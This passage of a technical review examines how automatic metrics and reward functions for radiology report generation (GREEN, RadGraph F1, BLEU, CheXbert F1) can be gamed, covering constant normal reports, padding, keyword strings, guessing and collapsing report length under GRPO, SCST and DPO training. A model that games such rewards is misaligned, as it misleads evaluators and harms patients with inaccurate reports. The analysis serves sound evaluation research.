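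In the last two columns, the constant report scores 0.915 on label accuracy but only 0.5 on AUC. Label accuracy is the share of the 14 disease labels on which the generated report and the reference agree. It is high here because each disease is rare in this collection, so "absent" is usually the right answer. AUC, the AUROC of the previous section, compares pairs of patients, one with the disease and one without, and counts a tie as half. The constant report gives every patient the same value, so every pair is a tie.

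For a yes-or-no label, AUC is also the average of the share of sick patients correctly reported as sick and the share of healthy patients correctly reported as healthy. Suppose five of 100 patients have an effusion. The constant report is right about 95 of them, but its AUC is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. A model that finds three of the five effusions and wrongly reports six others is right about only 92 patients, but its AUC is (0.60 + 0.94)/2 = 0.77. Accuracy ranks the model below the constant report, although only the model has learned anything from the images. The neural network in the table had the highest accuracy in the comparison, but its AUC was close to chance.

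One word-based score, CIDEr-D, did separate some systems from the baselines. It gives more weight to phrases that few reports contain, so stock sentences add little to the score. The constant report scored 0.293, while two of the published systems scored 1.335 and 1.490. A third, KERP, scored only 0.280, although it had the highest BLEU-1 of all.

The IU X-ray dataset is small and contains mostly normal cases, which favours a constant normal report, and the systems of 2020 were weak by current standards. But the metrics haven't changed, and *RadMatch* repeated the test with recent CT generators and found that fixed normal reports ranked at or near the top on several of them.

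### Padding

Whether repeating correct statements raises GREEN depends on its judge. *RadMatch* tests this directly on the 200 ReXVal candidates by repeating each one in full, adding five generic normal statements, or adding three hedged abnormal ones. It then compares the scores with the radiologists' error counts for the original reports.

| Addition to every candidate | Change in GREEN | GREEN's tau | Change in RadMatch's error count | RadMatch's tau |
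|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.62 | – | 0.80 |
| The whole report again | +0.08 | 0.63 | +0.02 | 0.80 |
| Five normal statements | −0.06 | 0.54 | +0.08 | 0.79 |
| Three hedged abnormal statements | −0.32 | 0.23 | +2.33 | 0.52 |

Repeating the report raised GREEN by 0.08 on average (95% interval 0.05 to 0.11), although the second copy gives the doctor no new information. Counting every match and every error twice would have left the ratio unchanged, so the judge presumably counts repeated matches more readily than repeated errors. If it had counted each match twice and each error once, a report with a score of g would have gained g(1 − g)/(1 + g), which is at most 0.17. The actual gain is about half that maximum, so the judge probably merges some repeats and counts others.

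A correlation study would not detect this weakness. GREEN's tau barely changed because every candidate was padded in the same way, so their order stayed much the same. GRPO, however, compares a padded draft with unpadded drafts for the same image, and an extra 0.08 could easily give it the highest score in the group.

Adding normal statements lowered GREEN, which goes against the earlier argument that a draft could gain by describing more structures as normal. The ReXVal candidates are radiologists' own reports, so they probably already contained the most common normal statements, and the five added ones matched little else in the references. RadMatch's count, which ignores normal statements that the reference doesn't mention, rose by only 0.08 errors per report, so few of the additions can have contradicted the reference. Much of GREEN's fall probably came from its judge counting harmless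 normal statements as false findings.

The hedged abnormal statements lowered GREEN by far more, so listing arbitrary diseases just in case doesn't improve the score. This is consistent with the guessing threshold. If each wrong claim adds one error, an increase of 2.33 errors from three claims means that at most 22% of the claims were right. At that rate, guessing lowers the expected score of any report whose GREEN is above about 0.28. The test doesn't cover a model that adds only the one abnormality it considers 40% likely, a case where the formula does favour guessing.

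Part of the fall in tau under this treatment comes from the test's design. The radiologists never read the padded reports, so the test compares scores for those reports with error counts for the unpadded versions.

### Leaving out the normal statements

Shortening a report to its abnormal findings can lower its score far more than padding raises it. *RadAgent* (Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from chest CT. The reference report describes large effusions on both sides, tiny kidney stones and a series of normal structures. One candidate copies all the normal statements, denies the effusion and leaves out the stones, yet scores 0.88 on GREEN. The other candidate has only two sentences, which report the effusions and describe the heart and large vessels as normal, and it scores 0.22.

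The formula gives these values for seven matches and one error (7/8) and for two matches and seven errors (2/9). The judge therefore seems to have counted each unstated normal finding as a significant omission. The worked example left open whether candidate B, the brief but correct report, would be penalised this way.

A doctor would draw the opposite conclusion from the two reports. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that readers normally assume a disease is absent if the radiologist doesn't mention it. They print only this one pair, chosen to illustrate the problem, but they describe a pronounced length bias in their experiments generally. Because of this bias, they reported disease-label F1 instead of GREEN.

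The effect of extra normal statements on GREEN depends on whether the reference contains them. The long CT candidate repeats the reference's normal sentences word for word, while the padding test, in which GREEN fell, added generic ones. A model has no access to the reference, but in some collections it can predict the normal sentences well. According to *RadMatch*, 955 of the 2,198 normal training reports in CT-RATE have closely similar wording. In MIMIC-CXR, the most common normal findings section accounts for only 1,136 of 62,101. Repeating a collection's stock normal sentences is therefore likely to raise GREEN more on CT-RATE than on MIMIC-CXR.

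### Keywords without sentences

RadGraph F1 compares extracted terms but doesn't check whether they form sentences, so a string of keywords can score higher than a readable report. Guo and colleagues give an example for a normal chest X-ray. The reference report describes clear lungs, no effusion or pneumonia, a normal heart size and intact bones. A readable candidate with the same content scores 0.500, while a string of keywords, including "lungs lungs clear clear" and "pneumonia no no no effusion effusion no", scores 0.750.

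The readable report loses points for using synonyms, with "cardiac silhouette is unremarkable" in place of the reference's "heart size is normal" and "osseous" in place of "bony". The keyword string reuses the reference's terms, which the extractor still detects without any grammar. BLEU gives the opposite ranking, with 0.167 for the readable report and 0.029 for the keyword string, because the keyword string contains hardly any of the reference's longer word sequences.

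Guo and colleagues take this as a reason to train on BLEU-4 instead. The example is a fair objection to using RadGraph F1 alone, but it is weaker support for BLEU-4, because Pino and colleagues' constant report beat three of four trained systems on that score.

### Changing a side or a negation

The most direct way to test a score is to introduce a factual error into a correct report and score the altered version against the original. For word-based scores, the effect can be calculated from the formulas. In a 150-word report, replacing one "left" with "right" lowers BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L by about 0.007 and BLEU-4 by about 0.017.

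In *CTest-Metric*, Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment on CT-RATE with eight scores. They told the language model Llama 3.1 8B to insert one, two or multiple errors into radiologists' reports. Most of the errors named the wrong side of the body or reversed a negation. The table shows how much each score changed from that of the unaltered report.

| Score | One error | Two errors | Multiple errors |
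|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | −0.08 | −0.13 | −0.61 |
| RadGraph F1 | −0.09 | −0.16 | −0.40 |
| BERTScore | small | small | −0.02 |

BERTScore hardly changed even when reports were full of errors, as its averaging over all tokens would suggest. GREEN changed most, but a single error lowered it by only 0.08, about what the formula gives for one wrong finding among 12. Duplicating a report in the padding test produced a gain of the same size. The two figures come from different kinds of scan, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that padding could roughly offset the penalty for a reversed diagnosis.

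The language model may have rewritten more of the text than one error required. RadGraph F1 fell by 0.09, which means that roughly one term in 11 no longer matched, and a CT report contains many more than 11 terms. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody independently checked the edits. Severity was not a main target, and they report side and negation errors together, so the results don't show which of the two a score detects less well.

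### Rewording without changing the meaning

Sharma and colleagues also measured how much harmless rewording changes each score. They instructed the same language model to rephrase reports from seven CT generators without changing the medical content, then scored both versions against the reference.

The word-based scores fell by between 1% and 49%, depending on the score and the generator. Changes in RadGraph F1 ranged from a 42% fall to a 69% rise. GREEN was one of the two most stable scores. These are percentages of scores that were already low, so they aren't directly comparable with the drops in the table above. They still show that a model could raise its RadGraph F1 substantially by learning the preferred vocabulary, without reading the scan any better.

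The other stable score was CRG, which compares only disease labels and adjusts for how common each disease is. It hardly moved because it ignores most of the report, and rephrasing rarely changes a label. But on 175 reports that Sharma and colleagues selected because the scores disagreed about them, CRG correlated negatively with clinicians' ratings, while GREEN's correlation was 0.70.

A radiologist reporting on a CT scan of the heart's arteries may describe a narrowing as "severe stenosis" or give a percentage such as 80%. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A multicenter benchmark and clinically structured metric for coronary CTA report generation*, replaced half of the descriptive terms with equivalent percentages. CIDEr fell by 0.50, although the meaning was the same. CIDEr is commonly scored out of 10 rather than 1, so this fall is smaller than it looks beside the others. Their own score,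 which first extracts the vessel, segment, abnormality and severity, didn't fall. They designed the test and the score together, so this result is weak evidence of how the score would handle rewording they hadn't planned for.

The same benchmark accidentally tested how the metrics score off-topic reports. Ye and colleagues ran several general-purpose CT models on these heart scans, and 98.7% of the reports from the worst model had nothing to do with the coronary arteries. BERTScore and RaTEScore still stayed in a narrow, high range across all the models, so a high score on either does not necessarily mean that a report is on the right topic.

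Rewriting the reference also changes the results. *ReXamine-Global* (2024) compares metric scores with expert judgments at hospitals in six countries, using 40 generated reports for each. The correlation between BLEU-2 and the expert scores was −0.48 with the Australian radiologists' original references and −0.10 with standardized versions of them. The generated reports were the same in both cases, so BLEU-2 was partly measuring the hospital's style, though with so few reports some of the change may be due to chance.

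### Which weaknesses a model can reach

A single constructed report can prove that a score has a weakness, but not that a model in training will exploit it, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce drafts that the model writes. Guo and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples for nine epochs with four drafts each, or about 360,000 drafts. If the starting model had a one-in-a-million chance of writing a string of keywords in each draft, the expected number of such drafts would be 0.36, and training would most likely never encounter one. The KL penalty would also discourage such drafts.

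Other faults are much closer to what models already write. Any supervised model produces some drafts with an extra stock normal sentence or with a doubtful finding left out, so training on a score that favours such drafts can reinforce them from the start. Models can also repeat themselves. When *RadMatch*'s developers ran MedGemma 1.5 4B on chest X-rays, it got stuck in loops under ordinary decoding, and they had to add a penalty for repeated text. Duplicated statements and recited normal findings are therefore more worrying than scrambled keywords, even though the keyword example looks worse.

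A model could still drift toward keywords gradually, since dropping "there is" from a sentence doesn't lower its RadGraph F1. But when Guo and colleagues trained a model on RadGraph F1, BLEU-4 rose slightly, from 0.118 to 0.123, so the model can't usually have been writing disordered keywords.

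## Training on word overlap, disease labels and RadGraph

Constructed reports can reveal a weakness in a score, but only a training run shows whether a model exploits it. Several teams have trained report generators on the simpler scores: word overlap, disease labels, RadGraph F1 and combinations of these. Their results disagree, most of all about RadGraph F1.

### Self-critical training

Before GRPO, most generators that used reinforcement learning relied on self-critical sequence training (SCST), a method from image captioning. The model writes two reports for each image. One is a sample, with some randomness in the choice of words, and the other is a baseline, usually the report the model gets by always taking the most probable word. Training then changes the log-probability of the sample in proportion to

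reward(sample) − reward(baseline).

Training makes a sampled report more likely if it scores above the baseline and less likely if it scores below. Unlike standard GRPO, SCST doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards, so two reports that differ slightly in wording cause only a small update. Its main drawback, as Guo and colleagues point out, is that using a single sample per image makes the updates noisy.

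Miura and colleagues (2021) introduced two rewards for this kind of training. The first is an F1 score for how well the medical terms in the generated report match those in the reference. The second also compares the sentence around each matching term with the most similar sentence in the reference, and discards the match if the two contradict each other. Delbrouck and colleagues quote results on MIMIC-CXR in which five-disease CheXbert F1 rose from 44.7 to 56.7 (out of 100) with either reward, while BLEU-4 fell from 11.5 to 11.1 with one and 11.4 with the other. The model trained on each reward scored highest on that reward. Delbrouck and colleagues add that evaluations by board-certified radiologists also improved.

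They then replaced the general medical terms with RadGraph's entities and relations. Their small generator had a one-layer text decoder and learned from 152,173 reports before SCST began. They trained it separately on each of the three versions of RadGraph F1 described earlier.

| Reward | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | CheXbert F1 (five diseases) | RadGraph, simple | RadGraph, partial | RadGraph, complete |
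|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 10.5 | 25.3 | 44.8 | 23.0 | 20.2 | 15.3 |
| Simple | 11.4 | 26.3 | 59.4 | 36.8 | 32.5 | 21.5 |
| Partial | 11.4 | 26.5 | 62.2 | 37.1 | 34.7 | 23.5 |
| Complete | 11.6 | 25.9 | 51.4 | 35.4 | 31.6 | 23.8 |

Every score rose with every version of the reward, so these runs show no sign that the model raised its reward at the expense of the other scores. The RadGraph scores rose by 40% to 72%, but BLEU-4 rose by only about 10%. The complete version, which is the strictest, produced the smallest gain in disease F1. The models also improved on IU X-ray, which they had not trained on. The complete score there rose from 18.1 to 32.2 under the complete reward. About three quarters of the sentences in IU X-ray describe normal findings, so better use of stock normal terms could account for part of the improvement.

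Nicolson, Dowling and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Data and a Semantic Similarity Reward for Chest X-ray Report Generation*, objected that RadGraph F1 penalizes paraphrase. They proposed a reward that uses CXR-BERT, a language model for radiology text, to turn each whole report into one vector, then takes the cosine similarity between the vectors of the generated and reference reports. They compared this reward with RadGraph F1 on several variants of a sentence about an opacity in the right lower lobe, possibly due to pneumonia.

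| Variant | RadGraph reward | CXR-BERT reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in other words | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Wrong lobe | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Tuberculosis instead of pneumonia | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Location left out | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Unrelated finding | 0.00 | −0.03 |

CXR-BERT handles the paraphrase much better, but both rewards score the wrong lobe higher than no location. A model that detects an opacity but can't locate it would score higher by naming a lobe, even if it was wrong every time. This example is a single sentence chosen to illustrate a different point, but the same incentive exists wherever a report with a wrong detail is closer to the reference in wording or meaning than one that omits the detail.

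Nicolson and colleagues also tested Med-Flamingo, a general medical model, by showing it five example reports and asking for a sixth. It identified almost no disease, with a macro CheXbert F1 of 0.001, but its RadGraph score was 0.210. R2Gen, a generator trained on chest X-rays, had a CheXbert F1 of 0.160 and a RadGraph score of 0.204. A model can therefore match a weak trained generator on RadGraph while recognizing almost no abnormalities, presumably by writing typical normal findings.

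### Four rewards on one model

Gundersen and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison of rewards. They had built RadVLM by fine-tuning the general model Qwen3-VL on more than a million chest X-ray examples. They then trained it with GRPO under the same settings, once each with RadCliQ, BERTScore, the complete version of RadGraph F1, and GLEU as the reward. GLEU is a relative of BLEU that counts matching sequences of one to four words and takes the lower of precision and recall.

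| Reward | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | CheXbert F1, micro | CheXbert F1, macro | RadGraph F1 | GREEN | RadCliQ (lower is better) | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 26.0 | 53.3 | 49.0 | 30.5 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 1.14 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 29.9 | 59.2 | 57.0 | 33.4 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 0.86 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 29.0 | 61.6 | 56.5 | 35.1 | 23.9 | 33.1 | 0.93 | 206 |
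| RadGraph F1 | 22.8 | 48.8 | 34.1 | 18.4 | 20.1 | 23.5 | 1.20 | 93 |
| GLEU | 29.8 | 59.2 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 25.3 | 33.7 | 0.92 | 209 |

Training on RadGraph F1 cut the average report from 207 characters to 93, and macro disease F1 fell by two fifths. RadGraph F1 rose by only 1.1 points, less than with any of the other three rewards. This is partly because the reward used the complete version of RadGraph F1, while the table reports the partial version.

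The F1 formula may explain the short reports, though Gundersen and colleagues didn't test this. As with disease labels, adding an item to the draft raises the expected F1 only if its chance of matching is more than half the current F1. Suppose the reference has 20 items, and a draft contains five stock items, three of which match. Its F1 is 2 × 3/(20 + 5) = 0.24, so a new item needs a chance of more than 0.12. If the model adds ten specific items and only one matches, F1 falls to 2 × 4/(20 + 15) = 0.23. The complete version is so strict that many correct descriptions would fail to match because the radiologist phrased them differently, and the model would learn to leave them out.

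GLEU doesn't have this problem because it takes the lower of precision and recall, and a short draft has low recall. Reports in the GLEU run stayed at their original length. RadCliQ includes RadGraph F1, but its other components presumably kept very short reports from earning high rewards. Reports in the RadCliQ run still became 17% shorter.

The three successful rewards improved every score in the table, including GREEN, which none of them includes. Gundersen and colleagues suspect that GREEN is slightly higher for the BERTScore and GLEU runs than for the RadCliQ run partly because those two runs produced longer reports. But length can't explain why GREEN rose from the starting model, whose reports were just as long as those from the BERTScore and GLEU runs.

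GLEU measures only word overlap, yet training on it raised micro disease F1 from 49.0 to 56.0. This is good evidence that the radiologist's wording conveys useful information about the patient, as Hein and colleagues argued. It doesn't show how much better the model reads the images, because F1 can rise without any improvement in detection. Suppose a model can sort 100 patients into 30 who have an 80% chance of effusion, 40 who have a 45% chance, and 30 who have no chance. If it reports an effusion only in the first group, its F1 is 0.67. If it also reports one in the second group, its F1 rises to 0.75 and its false claims rise from six to 28, although it sorts the patients no better than before.

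Performance on rare diseases improved less, with macro F1 rising by only three to five points. After training on RadCliQ, RadVLM outscored six other medical models from different teams on every metric except macro F1, where it scored 33.4, well below LLaVA-Rad (39.2) and CheXagent-2 (38.7).

### Similarity without detection

In another run, Gundersen and colleagues trained the general model Qwen3-VL on RadCliQ without first fine-tuning it on chest X-rays. This run shows what a model that starts with little knowledge of the subject learns from the reward.

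| Model | BERTScore | RadGraph F1 | RadCliQ (lower is better) | GREEN | CheXbert F1, micro | CheXbert F1, macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 42.0 | 10.8 | 1.67 | 21.9 | 35.3 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-VL after RadCliQ training | 55.8 | 22.5 | 1.05 | 25.8 | 47.4 | 22.3 |
| RadVLM before reinforcement learning | 53.3 | 19.0 | 1.14 | 29.1 | 49.0 | 30.5 |

RadGraph F1 more than doubled, while macro disease F1 rose by less than two points. The trained Qwen3-VL beat the fine-tuned RadVLM on BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and RadCliQ, but did worse on GREEN and both disease scores.

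Some of the improvement is harmless. Qwen3-VL's reports were long at first but became shorter within a few training steps. Learning the usual length and style of a findings section makes a draft easier to read and raises any similarity score. Micro F1 also rose by 12 points, so the model got better at mentioning common diseases when the radiologist did. But style accounted for enough of the reward that the model could overtake a specialist model on RadCliQ while remaining far behind it on rare diseases.

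### BLEU-4 as the reward

Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B separately on BLEU-4, a word-overlap score, and RadGraph F1, a clinical score. Training on BLEU-4 gave better disease labels, though one might expect the opposite. Training used the 10,000 MIMIC-CXR examples and four drafts per image mentioned earlier. Scores here run from 0 to 1.

| Reward | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Disease precision | Disease recall | Disease F1 |
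|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 0.118 | 0.277 | 0.526 | 0.431 | 0.474 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.123 | 0.281 | 0.529 | 0.440 | 0.480 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.143 | 0.293 | 0.569 | 0.455 | 0.506 |

BLEU-4 training also raised RadGraph F1 from 0.220 to 0.246. Guo and colleagues say that the RadGraph reward improved RadGraph F1, so it had an advantage only on that metric.

Training on BLEU-4 raised both disease precision and recall. A model that merely mentioned diseases more often would usually gain recall and lose precision, as in the effusion example, so this model must have made better use of the information it had. Besides the image, it had a prompt listing candidate findings, which were the positive labels from a separate disease classifier run on the same X-ray. The model could have improved by learning when to rely on those labels, without getting better at reading the image.

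The regular resets described earlier also favoured BLEU-4, because the validation score used to select the checkpoint gave each word-overlap measure ten times the weight of RadGraph F1. If Guo and colleagues used the same resets in the RadGraph run, they rewarded RadGraph F1 but kept the checkpoints that did well on other measures. This could have held back improvements that changed the wording. It could also have prevented the collapse that Gundersen and colleagues saw, because BLEU's brevity penalty would have ruled out any checkpoint that produced very short reports.

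The result suggests that, among drafts for one image, the draft with more of the radiologist's phrases often also has more of the right diseases. It doesn't make BLEU-4 a good measure of a report. BLEU-4 and disease F1 initially gave opposite directions for the update for about a quarter of drafts.

### Disease labels as the reward

Disease F1 ignores phrasing altogether, but Guo and colleagues reported that training consistently collapsed early on when they used it directly as the reward. They attribute the collapse to large differences in disease F1 between drafts for the same image. That explanation is incomplete, because their version of GRPO divides by the spread of each group's rewards, which removes the size of those differences. The small batches may have been at least as important.

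Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, made the same kind of reward work with a smaller model from the same family, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They used eight drafts per image instead of four, a batch size of 64 instead of 8, and a learning rate a third as high. Their reward was

R = F1 of the 14 CheXbert labels + γ × BLEU-2.

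The experiments compared three training schedules on MIMIC-CXR. The first used only the disease F1 (γ = 0), the second set γ to 0.25 from the start, and the third began with γ = 0 and switched to 0.25 for a second phase.

| Training | Precision | Recall | Disease F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.441 | 0.386 | 0.385 | 0.094 |
| Disease F1 | 0.486 | 0.617 | 0.514 | 0.046 |
| Disease F1 and BLEU-2 together | 0.481 | 0.615 | 0.510 | 0.081 |
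| Disease F1, then both | 0.493 | 0.614 | 0.516 | 0.097 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that mixing the two rewards from the start makes the model sacrifice accuracy for style, and that training in two phases avoids this. The disease scores, which range from 0.510 to 0.516, are too close to support that conclusion, and the paper gives no error bars or repeated runs. If the F1 of individual reports has a standard deviation of about 0.35, the average over the 3,858 test reports has a standard error of about 0.006, as large as the whole range. Comparing the models report by report on the same test set would reduce this error, but another training run could easily shift the scores by that much.

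The differences in BLEU-4 are much larger. When disease F1 was the only reward, BLEU-4 fell by half while disease F1 rose by a third. Adding a small BLEU term to the reward then restored the usual wording with almost no loss in disease F1.

Ties probably explain why BLEU-2 had so much influence with a weight of only 0.25. All eight drafts had the same disease reward in 35.5% of groups across the full training set, and in 16.9% of groups in the fifth of the data that Lu and colleagues selected for these runs. When BLEU-2 is added to the reward, it alone determines the ranking within a tied group, and dividing by the spread of the group's rewards gives it full weight there.

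Most of the rise in disease F1 came from recall, which went from 0.386 to more than 0.61, while precision rose by about 0.05. This fits with F1 rewarding guesses even when their probability of being right is low. The rise in precision suggests some real improvement too, but these values are averages over reports. If the software gives a precision of 0 to a draft with no positive labels, a model can raise its average precision by adding guesses to such drafts, as long as some are right.

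The reward and the test also used the same labeller, so any phrase that CheXbert mislabels in the model's favour would count as progress in both. Lu and colleagues increased the dependence on CheXbert by giving some words more weight during training. They calculated how strongly each word in a draft influenced CheXbert's output for the diseases in the reference, and multiplied the update for influential words accordingly. Masking the 10% of words with the most influence changed the labels in 32.7% of drafts, compared with 16.4% for randomly chosen words, which confirms that the weights identify words that affect CheXbert's labels. Words for side and size probably get little extra weight, since no label depends on them.

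Scores that measure more than labels show that this can have drawbacks. Lu and colleagues trained models with and without the extra weights, on either the full training set or 20% of it. For the weighted model, they chose the 20% mainly from images on which the starting model's drafts disagreed about the diseases.

| Training | Disease F1 | GREEN | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, all data | 0.507 | 0.261 | 0.246 |
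| CheXbert-based weights, all data | 0.516 | 0.311 | 0.289 |
| Equal weights, 20% of data | 0.502 | 0.278 | 0.262 |
| CheXbert-based weights, selected 20% | 0.516 | 0.258 | 0.231 |

The two weighted models have the same disease F1, which Lu and colleagues present as evidence that a fifth of the data is enough. But the model trained on less data scores 17% lower on GREEN and 20% lower on RadGraph F1. Its reports name diseases about as accurately but match the reference reports less well in other respects, which could include location, severity and normal findings. A developer who checked only disease F1, the score used for training, would miss this difference.

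### Headings, checklists and length

Adewuyi, Obayi and colleagues (2026), in *DobicVLM*, used simple rules for most of the reward. They wanted one that hospitals could inspect, without a neural network acting as judge. Their model started from MedGemma-4B, and they trained it first with SFT and then with GRPO on about 1,000 reports from one health facility. The reward has four components:

- Structure is 1 if the report has the right headings (indication, comparison, findings and impression) and 0 otherwise.
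- The checklist component is the share of a fixed list of anatomical terms, such as "cardiac silhouette" and "costophrenic angles", that the report mentions.
- Overlap is the ROUGE-L F1 between the two impressions.
- Length is 1 if the report is between 80 and 450 units long, and decreases gradually outside that range.

The reward's four components have weights of 0.30, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.05. If the weights follow the paper's order for the components, headings, checklist and length make up 0.65 of the reward. None of these three depends on the patient. The checklist gives the same credit for "the cardiac silhouette is enlarged" as for "the cardiac silhouette is normal".

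A normal template could therefore score 0.65 without access to the image. If its standard impression had an average ROUGE-L of 0.3 with the radiologists' impressions, its total would be 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.755. A report with the right headings and length might give the correct diagnosis but mention only 60% of the listed structures. If its impression had a ROUGE-L of 0.6, it would score 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.21 + 0.05 = 0.74, slightly less than the template, even though its ROUGE-L is twice as high.

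However, the fixed components should matter less as training continues. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a component that is the same for every draft has no effect. Once all six drafts for an image have the right headings, the right length and a complete checklist, their rewards differ only by the impression's ROUGE-L. The model then learns from word overlap with a short summary, and many patients are likely to have similar, normal impressions.

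The evaluation is more informative than most because people read the reports. Four Nigerian physicians, two of them radiologists, compared drafts for 69 patients with the radiologist's reports and rated each draft on a five-point scale, without knowing which model had written it. Adewuyi and colleagues give the results as acceptance rates.

| Criterion | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MedGemma-4B, untrained | DobicVLM |
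|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate impression | 10.7% | 26.3% | 27.2% |
| Medical terminology | 82.3% | 83.2% | 86.5% |
| Few invented findings | 41.0% | 68.8% | 65.1% |
| Completeness | 70.0% | 62.7% | 60.2% |
| Appropriate referral | 36.1% | 48.3% | 30.9% |

DobicVLM improved most on terminology, by 3.3 points over the model it started from. Accuracy of the impression rose by 0.9 points, and the other three ratings fell. Most of these changes are too small to interpret, because even if each model received 276 ratings, the standard error of a 27% rate would be about 2.7 points. Only the 17-point fall in appropriate referrals clearly exceeds the noise, and Adewuyi and colleagues attribute it to a reward that concentrates on the impression and limits length.

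Completeness fell slightly even though the checklist was supposed to increase it. The checklist may never have had much effect, or the physicians may not have regarded a list of normal structures as complete. Adewuyi and colleagues suggest that GRPO encouraged unsupported details and describe this as possible reward hacking. The physicians didn't rate the model after SFT alone, so the comparison can't separate the effect of GRPO from that of SFT. It shows only that the two stages together produced little measurable gain in diagnostic accuracy over untrained MedGemma.

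### Why the results conflict

Results differ most for training on RadGraph F1, which improved every score in one experiment, worsened nearly all of them in another and made little difference in a third. The table converts all changes to points out of 100. The disease scores use different labels and averaging methods, so only the direction and rough size of their changes are comparable.

| | Delbrouck and colleagues | Gundersen and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
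|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | SCST, one sample | GRPO, eight drafts | GRPO, four drafts |
| Weight of the KL penalty | none | 0.01 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| Change in disease F1 | +6.6 to +17.4 | −14.9 | +0.6 |
| Change in ROUGE-L | +0.6 to +1.2 | −3.2 | +0.4 |

The version of the score explains only part of the disagreement. Gundersen and colleagues used the complete version. Delbrouck and colleagues got their smallest gain in disease F1 with that version, but it was still a gain.

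The strength of the optimization probably matters more. Gundersen and colleagues generated over 1.2 million drafts and applied only a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model. Guo and colleagues generated about 360,000, used a penalty weight at least five times as large, and regularly returned to an earlier checkpoint. If very short reports do raise the complete RadGraph score, Gundersen and colleagues' model had far more opportunity to move toward them. SCST has no such penalty, but it doesn't magnify small differences in reward, and Delbrouck and colleagues used a much smaller model.

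GRPO's averaging over tokens may also have contributed to the short reports. The formula that Gundersen and colleagues give averages each draft's update over its own tokens, so each token in a short successful draft gets a larger push than one in a long successful draft. Guo and colleagues avoid this by averaging over all the tokens in a group of drafts. Averaging within each draft can only have amplified the problem, because the other three rewards used the same formula and didn't produce such short reports.

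The training references differ as well. Guo and colleagues discarded every report of fewer than 30 tokens before reinforcement learning. A brief draft scores lower against a long reference than against a short one, because it leaves more of the reference's items unmatched. RadVLM's own reports were only about 200 characters long when reinforcement learning began.

Differences in setup could also explain why training on disease labels collapsed in Guo and colleagues' runs but was stable in Lu and colleagues'. Neither team reran the other's reward under the other's settings, so it is unclear which difference was decisive. A reward that gives stable training with one algorithm and set of references may not do so with another.

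Results are more consistent across the experiments when metrics are combined. RadCliQ worked where RadGraph F1 alone failed, and adding BLEU-2 to disease F1 restored normal wording with little or no loss of disease F1. Each component seems to block some of the easy ways to raise the others. But combining them doesn't prevent errors that leave every component high, such as an effusion reported on the wrong side or a finding that both the model and the radiologist omitted.

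The four recent experiments also lack the most direct test, in which radiologists count the errors in reports before and after training. Gundersen and colleagues and Lu and colleagues used only automatic scores. Guo and colleagues thank a radiology department doctor for help with an evaluation but report no results from one. Adewuyi and colleagues had physicians rate reports on a scale rather than count errors, and did not include the comparison that would isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. RadCliQ training raised RadVLM's GREEN score by 3.6 points. A radiologist checking those reports against the images might find fewer invented effusions, or the same number in more familiar wording.

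## Model-judged scores as training reward and selection criterion

The rewards in the previous section's experiments mostly compare words, disease labels or extracted terms. GREEN instead uses a language model to list and count a report's errors. On ordinary reports, it follows radiologists' counts better than most older scores do, so it might be a safer reward. The most detailed test is CheXalign, in which Hein and colleagues trained the same chest X-ray models on GREEN and on BERTScore, which takes much less computation.

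### How CheXalign builds its pairs

The experiment started from two models that had already been through SFT. CheXagent has eight billion parameters. CheXagent-2 has three billion, is more accurate, and also takes the reason for the examination as input. The best- and worst-scoring of four drafts for each image formed a preference pair, with 80,000 training images for CheXagent and about 148,000 for CheXagent-2.

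The starting model wrote all of these drafts before preference training began, so a developer can score them in advance. This is much easier to organize than GRPO, which needs new scores at every step. At about a second per report, GREEN would take roughly a week to judge CheXagent-2's 592,000 drafts on one machine, but the developer can divide the work among many machines.

| Model | Score used to form pairs | Average words, preferred / rejected | Micro disease F1 (14 labels), preferred / rejected |
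|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent | GREEN | 56.3 / 52.7 | 66.8 / 50.6 |
| CheXagent | BERTScore | 55.1 / 52.1 | 68.0 / 48.8 |
| CheXagent-2 | GREEN | 54.4 / 45.6 | 58.7 / 41.6 |
| CheXagent-2 | BERTScore | 52.7 / 45.0 | 59.4 / 39.4 |

The preferred reports identify the diseases the radiologist reported much more accurately than the rejected ones do, so the pairs contain real clinical information. BERTScore separates accurate from inaccurate disease labels slightly better than GREEN does. The preferred reports are also longer, whichever score was used to form the pairs.

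By a rough calculation, if each pair contains the best- and worst-scoring of four drafts, the preferred report would have fewer significant errors in about 68% of pairs chosen with GREEN and 65% of those chosen with BERTScore. The calculation uses Xu and colleagues' study-by-study analysis, in which Kendall's tau was 0.20 for GREEN and 0.16 for BERTScore. If scores and error counts follow a normal distribution, these values correspond to Pearson correlations of about 0.31 and 0.25. The percentages are only indicative, because the tau values are not robust and come from reports by three different models. They suggest that GREEN may form only slightly better pairs than BERTScore, which takes less compute.

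Training can still work if about a third of the pairs are ranked the wrong way round, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over 80,000 images, but a consistent preference for longer reports won't.

### Five ways to learn from a pair

DPO, described earlier, minimizes −log σ(z), where z measures how much more the model has come to favour the preferred report w over the rejected report l. Hein and colleagues also tried four alternatives:

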